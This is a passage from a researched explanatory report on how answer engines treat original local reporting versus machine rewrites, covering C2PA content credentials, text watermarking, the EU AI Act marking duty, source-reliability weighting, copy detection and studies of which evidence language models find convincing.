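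Blocking has a more predictable effect. OpenAI tells site owners that they need to admit its search crawler to appear in ChatGPT's search. But a local paper can block the crawler only from its own website. If the Osierford paper did so, ChatGPT could no longer open the paper's report but could still open the twenty rewrites. The paper would lose the chance of a citation, and readers would still get a version of the story.

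A small paper also has less to bargain with. By the time OpenAI announced its partnership with Axios, it had deals with nearly 20 media organisations, covering more than 160 outlets. Through the partnership, OpenAI paid for new Axios newsrooms in cities such as Boulder, Colorado, and Huntsville, Alabama. That money supports original local reporting, but it goes to a national company rather than to the papers already in those cities.

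An engine that favours a publisher may later cite it much less. ChatGPT's citations of some major publishers have fallen by up to 90% while their Google rankings held steady, according to *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* (Crowe, 2026). The shares IPPR published in January 2026 may already be out of date.

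## Can a text carry proof of where it came from?

Readers of the Kalamazoo Beacon had no easy way to learn who ran it or how new it was. Publishers can attach a signed provenance record to a text, showing who made it, when, and how it has changed. AI companies can instead label machine-written text by hiding a statistical mark in everything their models write. The signed record can survive exact copying, and the hidden mark can also survive light editing. But a machine rewrite doesn't carry over the original's signed record, and rewording that rewrite usually removes the hidden mark.

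### How a credential works

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard for signed records called Content Credentials. Its technical specification, C2PA (2026), uses a photograph as its main example, but the same parts apply to text.

Suppose the Osierford resident writes the flood account in blogging software that supports the standard. The software records statements about the text, called assertions, such as when someone created it, with which program, and whether they used AI. One assertion contains a hash of the text, which is a fixed-length number that a function such as SHA-256 computes from a text of any length. Changing 4:10 to 4:00 in the account gives a completely different number, and there is no practical way to write another text with the same hash.

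The software then lists the assertions in a claim, with a hash of each. It signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A certificate from a recognised authority links the public key to a named signer. The assertions, claim and signature together make up the credential.

To check the credential, a program recalculates the hashes, verifies the signature and looks for the certificate authority on a trust list. If the hashes or signature don't match, someone has altered the text or the record. If they match but the authority isn't on the list, the record is intact but the program can't confirm the signer's identity. Users can add other authorities, or keep an "address book" of individual signers they trust.

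The signer usually isn't the author. C2PA's own trust list, introduced in 2024, is meant for certificates that belong to hardware and software. By default, the credential therefore shows that the blogging software recorded these statements, and the resident's name may be only what someone typed into a form. A companion specification, *Identity Assertion* (2024), lets a person or organisation prove control of a digital identity and state their role in the work.

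### Plain text and web pages

A photograph's file can store a credential, but a paragraph pasted into an email has no file of its own. C2PA added plain text to its standard in version 2.3, and version 2.4 has three methods for text, according to Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. Encypher sells signing services and says it wrote C2PA's text specification.

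| Where the credential goes | Typical use | If someone copies all the visible text | If someone quotes one paragraph | If someone reformats the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the page's HTML header, or in a separate file that the header links to | Web pages | Lost | Lost | The hash fails after any change to the HTML |
| In a comment or an opening block | Markdown files, source code | Survives only if the copy includes the block and is otherwise identical | Lost, or the hash fails | The hash fails after any change to the file |
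| In invisible characters at the end | Text that people paste between programs | Survives if the program keeps the characters | Lost, or the hash fails | Survives a change in how accents are encoded, but not a change of wording or punctuation |

The separate file is the standard's preferred method for web pages. The file's hash covers the stored HTML, so changing the page's code invalidates the credential even if every word stays the same. *c2pa_html*, a software library for this method, describes this as deliberate. A site that puts a different advert or menu into its HTML for each visitor would have to sign every version. A passage that an answer engine cuts out of the page has no header, so the engine would need to check the credential before cutting.

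The invisible characters come from Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. Unicode has 256 "variation selectors", which normally choose between versions of the character before them. A byte also has 256 possible values, so software can turn each byte of the credential into one invisible character. A 5,000-byte credential would add 5,000 invisible characters to a 300-word post that has about 1,800 visible ones.

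In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, the Unicode specialists Constable and Hadley (2026) objected that this method uses valid characters in a way that breaks Unicode's rules, though they accepted that it is unlikely to disrupt search or text display. C2PA's own specification recommends the method only where no other is feasible, according to the documentation of *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a library that implements it.

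### The flood account, from signing to rewrite

Suppose the resident publishes the account with a valid credential and a timestamp from the morning after the flood. Anyone can then check a neighbour's copy of the whole page file, but not two sentences that the neighbour pastes into a community forum.

Two days later, the local paper publishes an article that uses the time 4:10 from the resident's account. Content Credentials let a publisher record the works used to make a new one. These works are called "ingredients", and C2PA's explainer compares the resulting record to a family tree. If the paper's software lists the resident's account as an ingredient, readers can trace the time back to it even though the article has no link. The credential usually doesn't contain the ingredient itself, so readers would be relying on the paper's software, which checks the ingredient's credential when it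 adds the ingredient and records the result.

Then a content farm gives the paper's report to a language model, which writes a new text with a different hash and no credential. The farm could sign the new text with a valid signature and an accurate date, but list no ingredients. Stronger cryptography wouldn't restore the lost link to the paper's report, because checking software can confirm what a credential contains but can't detect what the farm left out.

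C2PA has a way to recover credentials that have been separated from their content. A publisher can store a copy of the credential in an online repository, along with a fingerprint calculated from the content that also matches near-duplicates. Someone who finds an unsigned copy of the resident's account could use its fingerprint to look up the credential. A machine rewrite is unlikely to be close enough to match.

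### Marking machine text instead

If an original's credentials are lost in a rewrite, the rewrite could carry a mark of its own. Google has put a hidden watermark called SynthID-Text into Gemini's answers since 2024. In August 2026 Anthropic announced a watermark based on the same method for every Claude model released after 2 August. Users can't turn it off. In *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday explain how the method works and test an open-source version.

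A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing it at random according to the probabilities it has calculated. SynthID-Text instead draws several candidates for each token. It scores each candidate using a secret key and the preceding tokens, then picks one through a knockout tournament that favours higher scores. The scores look random to anyone without the key, and the text reads normally.

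A simplified version with one round and two candidates shows why length matters. Suppose each score is 0 or 1 with equal chance. In ordinary text, half of the tokens would score 1. In marked text, the winner scores 1 unless both candidates score 0, which gives a chance of three in four. But if the model draws the same token twice, there is nothing to choose between, and the chance stays at one half. If *c* is the probability of drawing the same token twice, then:

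$$P(\text{score}=1)=\frac{3}{4}-\frac{c}{4}$$

The detector uses the key to recalculate the scores, then averages them. For *T* tokens of unmarked text, the average is about 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5/√*T*.

| Marked text | *c* | Expected average | Tokens | Standard deviations above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short comment | 0.2 | 0.70 | 25 | 2 |
| Article | 0.2 | 0.70 | 400 | 8 |
| Computer code | 0.9 | 0.525 | 400 | 1 |

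About 2% of unmarked texts would reach two standard deviations by chance, which is too many for a search engine that checks billions of pages. A score of eight standard deviations would almost never happen by chance. Watermarked code is still hard to detect because the model has few acceptable choices when writing it. SynthID-Text runs more rounds than this, which strengthens the signal, but it has the same weakness. Nemecek and colleagues found detection on code was near chance. On prose, the watermark affected measured quality no more than changing the random seed did.

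Rewording removes the mark because each token's score depends on that token and the ones before it. Changing a few words alters the scores of those words and the next few, so changing most of the words brings the average back to about 0.5.

Published detection results are mixed. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), the detector recognised only 20% of texts with a SynthID mark and wrongly flagged 5.4% of texts without one. Paraphrasing removed the mark from 58 of the 59 texts the detector had recognised. The same paper cites an earlier test that detected 49.8% of marked texts after paraphrasing and 23.2% after translation. The earlier test detected a larger share of paraphrased texts than the newer test did of unaltered ones, which suggests that the results depend heavily on the set-up.

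At the lower figures, the mark would be nearly useless for sorting web pages. Suppose a quarter of pages are machine-written and all of those carry the mark. The detector would correctly flag 5% of all pages (20% of a quarter) and wrongly flag about 4% (5.4% of the rest), so nearly half of the flagged pages would be human-written. The systems now in use may do better, but as Nemecek and colleagues point out, nobody outside Google or Anthropic can check, because neither company has released matching outputs with and without the watermark or disclosed its detector's settings. Anthropic has promised a public detection service.

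A content farm can also avoid the mark by running a downloadable model on its own computers. Software adds the mark as the model picks each token, and a farm that runs the model itself can leave that step out.

The mark shows that a model took part in writing a text, not that the text is second-hand. Anthropic acknowledges that a person's own writing also carries the mark if Claude has edited it, so tidied-up accounts are a problem for the mark as well as for the detectors described earlier. Masnick (2026) argues on the technology site Techdirt that a label as crude as "some AI was used" lumps non-native English speakers and some disabled writers together with abusers. OpenAI raised a similar concern about non-native speakers in 2024, when it explained why it had not released a text watermark it had built.

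### The marking duty in EU law

Anthropic's timing follows from Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The article requires companies that provide generative AI to mark their systems' output, including text, in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as artificial. Separately, organisations that use AI to generate or manipulate text and publish it to inform people about matters of public interest must disclose that the text is artificial, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

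The Act doesn't prescribe a technique. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code of practical steps on 10 June. About 190 organisations had signed it by August, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The code accepts watermarks as one technique and commits signatories to providing detection systems. In *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), the law firm Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference point for showing compliance.

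The law could make machine rewrites easier to recognise, particularly those from large companies' models. But a publisher could comply fully by disclosing that its flood story was machine-written, without naming the resident or the paper whose report the model had reworded. A content farm might also claim the exemption by having someone glance at each article, and a regulator would have to show that this wasn't a real review.

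### Older and cheaper evidence

The resident already has some evidence of origin without Content Credentials. Whoever controls a web address controls what appears there, and a browser's secure connection confirms that a page came from that address. Five years of posts about Weir Lane under one address are hard for a newcomer to fake. Registration records can help too, as they did with the political sites in the previous section. But a saved copy of a page doesn't carry proof of the secure connection, and if the resident lets the registration lapse, someone else can buy the address.

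A dated archive copy fills part of that gap. Anyone can ask the Internet Archive to save a public page, and the archive records the time. Because a third party holds the copy, a reader doesn't have to take the resident's word for when the account appeared. The copy also survives if the resident's site goes offline. Copies saved before and after the resident corrects the kitchen clock would show what changed. But archives can't save pages behind a login, and some sites block them.

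A trusted timestamp doesn't require publishing the text. The resident's software sends a hash of the text to a timestamping authority, which adds the time and signs the result. The authority never sees the text. Anyone who later receives the text can recalculate the hash to confirm that this exact version existed by the signed time. C2PA's guidance for implementers describes timestamps as "proof of existence", and a Content Credential can include one.

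An archive copy or a timestamp shows that a text existed by a certain date, but the text may be much older. If the resident first timestamps the account on Thursday, a plagiarist who timestamped a copy on Wednesday has the earlier proof. The resident therefore needs to get a timestamp or an archive copy on the day of publication.

Signed feeds suit people who publish often. A feed is a machine-readable list of a site's latest posts, and Atom, a common feed format, lets publishers sign it. A local news service that holds a rainfall observer's public key could then accept each day's reading automatically and detect any change made in transit. Few readers would see the signature, and like the other signatures, it no longer verifies once the text is reworded.

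The resident can make an archive copy and get a timestamp in a few minutes, and these would settle most disputes over who published first. A full credential also records edits and identifies a signer, and it is attached to the file. This is more useful to a photographer whose pictures pass through several editors than to someone whose account stays on one page.

### A signature doesn't make a text true

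The operators of the Kalamazoo Beacon could have put valid signatures on all of its stories, and a reader who mistook the badge for an endorsement would have been worse off than without it. C2PA's own explainer says that provenance alone can't show whether content is true, accurate or factual.

A signature can link a text to other texts by the same signer. If the same person has signed rainfall readings for six years and the official gauge agrees with them, a reader has some reason to trust the time that person gives for the flood. If the resident signs the account and later denies having written it, the signature is evidence against the denial. Both uses require a signer whom readers can recognise, so the identity assertion matters more to a small source than the standard credential does.

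The signatures may also not be secure enough for this. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, by eleven security researchers (Golaszewski et al., 2026), calls C2PA promising but advises against relying on it yet for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. In the resident's dispute with the council, an archive copy and a witness who can answer questions would be safer evidence than a credential alone.

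Naming the signer can also put people at risk. Masnick describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a film-maker wants to pass on footage of corporate wrongdoing anonymously. Her editing software supports C2PA and asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it. C2PA's core standard doesn't require a creator's identity, and software can remove some details from a credential, but a source has to know they are there. A council tenant may have good reason to publish an account of the blocked culvert anonymously.

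### Can small publishers sign?

C2PA says that organisations of any size can use its standard, because it is royalty-free and open-source tools exist, but these tools are for programmers. Encypher's free library, for example, puts a finished credential into a text, but the publisher has to create and sign the credential with other software. Encypher recommends its own commercial service for that step and also mentions C2PA's free tools. The publisher also needs a certificate from an authority on the trust list, or most checking software will report the signer as unknown.

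The resident could make a certificate at home and post it on the site. Neighbours could add it to their software's address book, but strangers would have no reason to. It would be easier if the company that hosts the blog automatically signed every post with its own certificate, since C2PA's trust list is meant for software. The resident wouldn't need to understand any of it. But a content farm could use the same host and get the same signature.

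C2PA says it doesn't intend to create a two-tier system in which people trust unsigned work less, but it answers "Maybe" to the question of whether readers should distrust media without credentials. If search engines rewarded signatures before hosts offered them to everyone, the local paper's owners could probably sign their work years before the resident could. The next section discusses how a ranking system could weigh origin without putting people like the resident at a disadvantage.

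### Who uses the signals

Most known adoption involves pictures and video from large organisations. The news agency AFP tested Content Credentials during the 2024 US presidential election. *仏AFPとDalet、ニュース動画の来歴証明で提携 C2PA標準を配信ワークフローに統合へ* (久遠, 2026), an article on a Japanese trade site, reports that AFP is now working with the media software company Dalet on a trial for news video, due in the first quarter of 2027. An AFP executive wants publishers to go further than Article 50 and watermark all content, whether AI made it or not. The UK government announced a trial on some of its own material in October 2026, in Government Communications' *Content Credentials*. When C2PA announced version 2.3, it described millions of users attaching credentials to photos, videos and other media, but that figure doesn't show how many small publishers sign text.

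Credentials help people find a page only if search systems read them. C2PA's explainer lists better information for indexers and platforms as one of its goals, but its example is a social network checking that a news video came from the account that posted it. The explainer names no search or answer engine that ranks pages by their credentials, and none is publicly known to do so for text. For now, a resident who signs the flood account gives evidence to people who have already found the page, but signing isn't known to make the page easier to find.

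An engine that did read credentials could use them most easily on exact copies. Google already groups similar pages and picks one to show, and a timestamp from the morning after the flood would be a good reason to pick the resident's page over a larger site's copy from the following week. Rewrites would be harder, because the engine would have to recognise that twenty differently worded pages are based on the resident's account before the earlier date could count in the resident's favour.

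## Can a system weigh sources without burying unknown ones?

A search system that can't determine which of twenty-two pages came first could still favour trusted sources by using source weights, numbers that raise or lower a page's score according to where it comes from. Engineers can set the weights by hand, or software can learn them from how often sources agree. Hand-set weights tend to rank an unknown witness's page below any moderately relevant page from a news site. Learned weights work better for small sites, but copied pages can distort them. To avoid burying unknown sources, a system must distinguish a source that nobody has checked from one that is often wrong, but most published methods store both facts as one number.

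### Fixed weights

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply a page's similarity to the query by a weight for its type of source:

$$\text{score}(q,d)=\text{sim}(q,d)\times\lambda(s_d)$$

Here sim(*q*, *d*) measures how close the vectors of the query and the page are, with a maximum of 1, and *λ*(*s<sub>d</sub>*) is the weight for the page's source type. The researchers chose the weights by judgement, for health information:

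| Source type | Weight |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed | 0.95 |
| Government | 0.90 |
| Established news | 0.75 |
| Organisation report | 0.70 |
| Blog | 0.50 |
| User-generated | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 |
| AI-generated | 0.30 |

Suppose a system used these weights for a query about the flood on Weir Lane. The Osierford resident's blog has a similarity of 0.90, so it scores 0.90 × 0.50, or 0.45. A rewrite on a site that the system classes as established news has a similarity of 0.65, but it scores 0.49 and ranks higher. A council press release would need a similarity of just over 0.50 to outrank the blog.

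The resident's account does even worse if the system fails to recognise the site as a blog. As an unknown source, it scores 0.32, compared with 0.27 for an AI-generated page with the same similarity. Even that small gap exists only if the system identifies the second page as AI-generated. Content farms don't label their pages that way, so the system could class both pages as "unknown" and give them the same weight.

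Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested the weights on 120 health documents, including ten misleading ones they had written on topics similar to those of their ten queries. For each query, the system took the 15 most similar documents, applied the weights and kept the top five. The share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%. The gain is puzzling because the researchers defined relevance by topic alone, and a source's type doesn't indicate its topic. In this small collection, the documents with high weights may have happened to be more on topic.

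The weights only reduced the number of places held by misleading documents from 16 to 14 of the 50 available. These documents lost places on four queries, kept the same number on four and gained on two. This was also an easy test, since every misleading document carried a low-weight label. The researchers point out that someone who knew about the weights could give a false page a higher-weight label.

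They also varied the gap between the highest and lowest weights, using four of the queries. Without weights, half of the top five documents were relevant. A gap of 0.25 raised the share to 55%, and gaps of 0.65 and 0.89 both raised it to 80%. They conclude that the results don't depend on a precise choice of weights, but raising the blog weight from 0.50 to 0.55 would be enough to put the resident's account back above the news rewrite.

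An optional step adjusts the weights after each query, using feedback on the documents in the top five. Over ten queries, the weights for government, peer-reviewed, news and organisation sources all rose. The weights for blogs and unknown sites didn't change, because types that never reach the top five get no feedback. A low starting weight can therefore prevent a source's weight from ever rising.

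Rating sites individually is more precise than giving all blogs the same weight. NewsGuard sells such ratings for news sites, but people have to make them, and a personal blog with forty posts is unlikely to have one. The designers of a search system that uses the ratings then have to decide how to score unrated sites. If unrated sites get a low score, the resident's posts disappear from the results. If they get an average score, so does the Kalamazoo Beacon, the campaign site posing as a newspaper, until someone reviews it. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024) raise a similar objection to an earlier system that sorted documents into high and low credibility by reputation. They argue that this method doesn't suit sources with obscure reputations and that a good reputation doesn't guarantee reliability.

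### Weights learned from agreement

Software can instead estimate a source's reliability from what the source states. In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) did this at Google on a very large scale. Their software extracted facts from web pages in a three-part form, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA". It then had to estimate both which facts were true and which sources were accurate. These estimates depend on each other, since accurate sources tend to state true facts, and facts are more likely to be true if accurate sources state them.

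The software handles this circularity by going round it repeatedly. By default it assumes that every source is right 80% of the time. From that it estimates how likely each stated fact is to be true, giving more weight to a value that several sources support. It then updates each source:

$$\text{accuracy of a source}=\frac{\text{sum of the probabilities that its facts are true}}{\text{number of its facts}}$$

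The model uses the new accuracies to recalculate the probabilities of the facts, then uses those probabilities to recalculate the accuracies, and repeats this until the values barely change. A separate part of the model estimates how often the extraction software misread a page, so that a site doesn't lose trust because of the software's mistakes.

The results were encouraging for little-known sites. The researchers hand-checked 100 sites with accuracy scores above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy, but only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by accuracy. Links are a poor guide to whether a site's facts are right, and this method can assess accuracy without them.

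However, most sites stated too few facts to score. The software could score only sources from which it had extracted at least five facts, which were about 119 million of more than two billion pages and 5.6 million of 26 million websites. The facts also had to fit a fixed list of relations, such as nationality or date of birth, and no such list is likely to include when water came up through a culvert. The resident's site would therefore probably have no score. This is better than a low score, which Dong and colleagues deliberately avoid giving to sources just for having few facts.

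Hwang and colleagues brought the same loop to RAG. Their system puts a set of test questions to each source separately, and a language model answers from that source's documents or says "I don't know". At first every source has one vote. The system picks the winning answer to each question, scores each source by how often it agreed with the winners, turns the scores into voting weights and votes again:

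$$w_i=\frac{\text{answers from source } i \text{ that match the winner}}{\text{answers from source } i \text{ other than "I don't know"}},\qquad v_i=N\,w_i-1$$

Here *w<sub>i</sub>* is the estimated reliability of source *i*, *v<sub>i</sub>* is its voting weight, and *N* is the number of sources.

In one of their examples, the question is when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* came back. Of six sources, two gave November 2018, one gave November 2017 and three gave no answer. A simple majority vote picks 2018, which is wrong. The estimated reliabilities were 0.26 and 0.32 for the two sources that gave 2018, and 0.89 for the one that gave 2017. The formula turns these into weights of 0.56, 0.92 and 4.34, so the one source for 2017 outweighs the other two by 4.34 to 1.48.

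The researchers also estimated the reliability of two politicians and one account on the social network X, using Google News to check their claims. The estimates were close to those from fact-checkers: 0.175 against 0.165 for one politician, 0.539 against 0.606 for the other, and 0.660 against 0.738 for the account. The system judged about 95% and 93% of the politicians' claims correctly, but only 80% of the account's. The account posted breaking news, and other outlets had published less that could confirm or contradict it. They would usually have published even less about a flooded lane in a small town.

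Scoring sources only on the questions they answer is fair to specialised ones, since a blog about one street doesn't lose points for ignoring football. But if only one source answers a question, its answer counts as correct. A site that made only claims nobody else had made would therefore get a perfect score, whether its owner had witnessed the events or made them up.

To save computing time, the system works down its list from the most reliable source and stops once four sources have given an answer. With 1,000 sources, this cut the number of model calls per question from 1,000 to about nine, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%. Stopping at four answers could also help the resident on a narrow question, because sources with no information about the culvert don't count toward the four. On a broad question about the flood, four better-established sites would answer first, and the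 system would stop before reaching the resident.

### When copies vote

The loop works only if sources make mistakes independently. Suppose one rewrite of the Osierford paper's report mistakenly says that water reached Weir Lane at 4:50, the time the river topped its bank, instead of 4:10. Nineteen other sites copy the error. When Hwang and colleagues' system checks the arrival time, it finds 4:50 in twenty sources and 4:10 in two, the resident's account and the paper's report.

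In the first round, 4:50 wins by 20 votes to 2. If this were the only test question, each copying site would get a reliability of 1 and a weight of 22 × 1 − 1, or 21. The resident and the paper would each get a reliability of 0 and a weight of −1, so in the next round their support would count against their own answer. More rounds can't fix this, because the system measures reliability by agreement with the copied answer.

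Researchers have since looked for a firmer starting point. Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argue that relations between documents reveal consistency or conflict but not reliability. Several recent methods they describe rely on such relations, for example by taking the majority answer or choosing a set of documents that don't contradict each other. Their own system adds human feedback. It links documents that support or contradict each other and gives each document a trust score between 0 and 1. It looks for scores that are similar for documents that support each other, that aren't both high for documents that contradict each other, and that match users' ratings of the few documents that have any.

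Feedback on one page therefore spreads to pages that users have never rated. If readers vouch for the local paper's report and the resident's account supports it, the account gains trust too, as does every accurate rewrite. When all the linked pages agree and only one has a rating, the formula's best solution gives them all that page's score, so the scores can't be used to distinguish the resident's account from the copies. The method also depends on feedback from readers who know what happened, and few people outside Weir Lane do.

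Li and Chen report better retrieval and more correct answers than earlier methods, even with sparse or partly wrong feedback. But their test was easier than the web. Two of the three question sets had no information about sources, so the researchers invented source groups and never put true and false documents in the same group. A rating on one false document could then lower the scores of other false documents without affecting any true ones.

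Their ranking formula is kinder to unknown sources than multiplication is, because it adds trust to similarity:

$$\text{score}=\alpha\times\text{trust}+(1-\alpha)\times\text{similarity}$$

If we use the fixed weights from the earlier example as trust scores and set *α* to 0.3, the resident's account scores 0.78 and the news rewrite scores 0.68. The rewrite scores lower until *α* reaches 0.5, where the two scores are equal.

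### How much agreement should count

The value of another report depends on how the reporter came by the claim. A likelihood ratio measures this value as the chance of getting the report if the claim is true, divided by the chance of getting it if the claim is false. Suppose a witness is three times as likely to say that water came through the culvert at 4:10 if it did than if it didn't. If five witnesses watched independently, their ratios multiply to 3⁵, or 243. If only one watched and the other four reports are copies of that account, the combined ratio is still 3.

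If the claim starts with a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9, the five witnesses raise the odds to 27 to 1, or about 96%. The one witness and four copies raise them to 1 to 3, or 25%. A system that mistakes the copies for witnesses will therefore put the chance at about 96% when it should be 25%.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman set out the reasoning for expert opinion. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a novice who can't judge an argument should side with the larger number of experts, and imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Let *H* be the claim, and *X* and *Y* the facts that two people assert it. The combined likelihood ratio is:

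$$\frac{P(X,Y\mid H)}{P(X,Y\mid\text{not }H)}=\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X,H)}{P(Y\mid X,\text{not }H)}$$

The last fraction measures the evidence the second person adds. A blind follower repeats the guru whether or not the claim is true, so the fraction is 1 divided by 1 and the follower adds no evidence. The same holds for a follower who repeats 40% of the guru's true claims and 40% of the false ones, even though this follower can be exactly as reliable as the guru.

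Goldman requires only that the second person be more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false, so they need not be fully independent of the first. Another eyewitness qualifies, and so does someone who heard the first account and tested it. The Osierford reporter took the time from the resident but also walked the lane and talked to an engineer. Suppose the reporter would print the resident's time in 90% of cases if it was right and 60% if it was wrong, because the checks sometimes expose a mistake. The report then multiplies the total by 1.5, bringing it to 4.5. The twenty rewrites don't change the total, because their software would have been just as likely to reword a wrong time.

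In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but disputes Goldman's general principle that dependent opinions add no evidence. Coady argues that the formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption and that Goldman's examples are unconvincing. For search, the evidence a copy adds depends largely on how the copier chooses what to copy. An editor who republishes only accounts that stand up to checking gives readers some evidence by republishing one. Goldman's own formula divides the probability that a copier repeats a claim if it is true by the probability that they repeat it if it is false. That fraction is above 1 for the editor. It is close to 1 for a content farm that rewrites whatever attracts clicks, or below 1 if false stories attract more.

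### Catching copies by their mistakes

To apply this, a system has to know who copied whom, and websites rarely disclose copying. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, give the premature obituary of Steve Jobs as an example of a false report that spread across several sources. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, found a way to infer copying from the errors that sources share. Independent sources often agree on the truth, since there is only one, but seldom make the same mistake out of the many possible.

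For one set of real data, the researchers assumed that a source is wrong 20% of the time, that each fact has 100 possible wrong values, and that a copier takes 80% of its values from the source it copies. With those settings, each fact that two sources both state changes the odds that one copied the other:

| The two sources give | Chance if independent | Chance if one copies | Odds of copying multiply by |
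|---|---|---|---|
| The same true value | 0.64 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| The same false value | 0.0004 | 0.16 | 400 |
| Different values | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.2 |

One shared error is as strong a sign of copying as about 33 shared truths. The software can't spot errors without an estimate of the truth, which itself depends on which sources copied, so it estimates truth and copying in turn. It then discounts probable copies instead of discarding them, since a copier may add facts of its own. If all twenty rewrites were certain to depend on each other, the software would count them as 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 and so on, or 1.25 votes in total.

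In the paper's opening example, five sources list where five researchers work. One source is right about all five, but two others have copied a source with several mistakes. A majority vote gets three of the five researchers wrong. Discounting the copies corrects two of those, and learning how accurate each source is corrects the third.

The researchers also tried the method on listings from 877 online bookshops, checking the listed authors for 100 books against the covers. A majority vote was right for 71 books. The method was right for 79 when it learned each shop's accuracy, 83 when it allowed for copying, and 87 when it did both. In a simulation with many copiers, however, learning accuracy while ignoring copying did worse than a plain vote, because the system gave the most weight to the most-copied mistakes. Popularity was again a poor guide, since a majority vote among the ten bookshops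 that other shops seemed to copy most was right for only 58% of the books.

Machine rewriting weakens this method because a language model can correct the mistakes that reveal copying. If it fixes a misspelt street name and a wrong date, the two sources agree only on true facts, and each of those raises the odds of copying by a factor of only 1.2. If it adds a new mistake, the odds fall to a fifth, and the rewrite looks more independent than a faithful copy would. Changing the wording alone doesn't have this effect, because the method compares facts, and "at ten past four" and "4:10 a.m." would still match once software had extracted the time.

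The researchers' tests of deliberate deception support the same conclusion. The tests simulated groups of sources trying to pass off a false value as true against 25 ordinary sources. A thousand crude copiers failed, but a group of four succeeded when one member was right about everything else and the other three copied about 80% of their other values from it and picked the rest at random. Rewrites of a mostly accurate local report look much like this group of four.

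It would help to change the model's assumption that an independent source usually has the true value. That is reasonable for facts like who wrote a book, but not for a detail that one person saw at 4:10 in the morning. If a site with no reporter in Osierford gives that exact time, it almost certainly got it from somewhere else, so agreement on a rare true detail can be nearly as strong a sign of copying as a shared error. The dates of the pages would then suggest which came first. None of these copy-detection studies tested text that a language model had rewritten, so they don't show how well this would work.

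Computing time is another obstacle. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (Li, Dong and colleagues) reports that checking for copying can make the search for true values ten to a hundred times slower, and proposes faster algorithms. *Knowledge-Based Trust* left copy detection across billions of web sources as an open problem. Copying can also happen in chains, as when the Osierford rewrites copied the newspaper, which had copied the resident. *Global Detection of Complex Copying Relationships Between Sources* (Dong, Berti-Equille and colleagues) treats such chains as a separate problem from several sites copying one original. A system that checked only the twenty-two pages about one flood would have far fewer comparisons to make, but also fewer facts to compare.

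### What language models find convincing

An answer engine's language model also weighs sources that disagree, whether or not anyone has assigned them weights. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models pairs of real web passages that supported opposite answers to questions such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and recorded how often the models' answers agreed with each passage.

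Relevance to the question mattered most. Adding one line saying that the text was about the question made a passage win noticeably more often. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral either made no difference or slightly hurt its chances. The models were from 2023 and saw only the text, not the site's name or address. If newer models behave similarly, a rewrite headed "What caused the Osierford flood?" has an advantage over a diary entry that begins with the resident hearing water under the floor.

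A source's name can affect which of two conflicting claims a model favors. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) showed 13 freely downloadable models pairs of tables about an invented person, place or product, attributed to invented sources. The tables in each pair differed in one fact, such as a date of birth. Eleven of the 13 models preferred either a government agency or a newspaper to either a private individual or a social media user. All of them preferred a named source to none, and a popular source to a less popular one. Most had a slight preference for a newspaper from the same place as the subject, which would help a local paper against a distant one.

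The two results are consistent if models use the source mainly to choose between otherwise equal texts. For the resident, which sources the models prefer matters more than how strongly they prefer them. If the council says the river caused the flooding and the resident says the culvert did, most of these models would lean towards the council, although the council has a stake in the answer.

Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse a model's preference for a more credible one. Extra training reduced this effect by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) reports that when the retrieved pages don't conflict, models favour several paraphrases of one piece of evidence over several independent pieces. When pages openly contradict each other, repetition influences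 the models less and they begin to favour distinct information.

The evidence on whether exact repetition sways models is mixed. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) cites work in which word-for-word repeats from a single source swayed models as strongly as support from several sources. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), most models heavily discounted exact repeats. That paper also found that a message's claimed origin changes how much weight a model gives it, even if nothing confirms the claim. Reworded copies can still sway a model that ignores identical ones, because they look like separate reports. As in the NAVER simulation, the damage comes partly from the number of copies, so a system would do better to group them before the model reads them.

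### Unknown is different from unreliable

A system that weighs sources can make two mistakes. It can trust a fake, as ChatGPT did with the Kalamazoo Beacon, or ignore a witness. Lowering the weight of unknown sites reduces the first mistake and increases the second. The right balance depends on what each mistake costs. If *p* is the chance that an unknown page is right, showing it is worthwhile when:

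$$p>\frac{\text{harm if false}}{\text{harm if false}+\text{benefit if true}}$$

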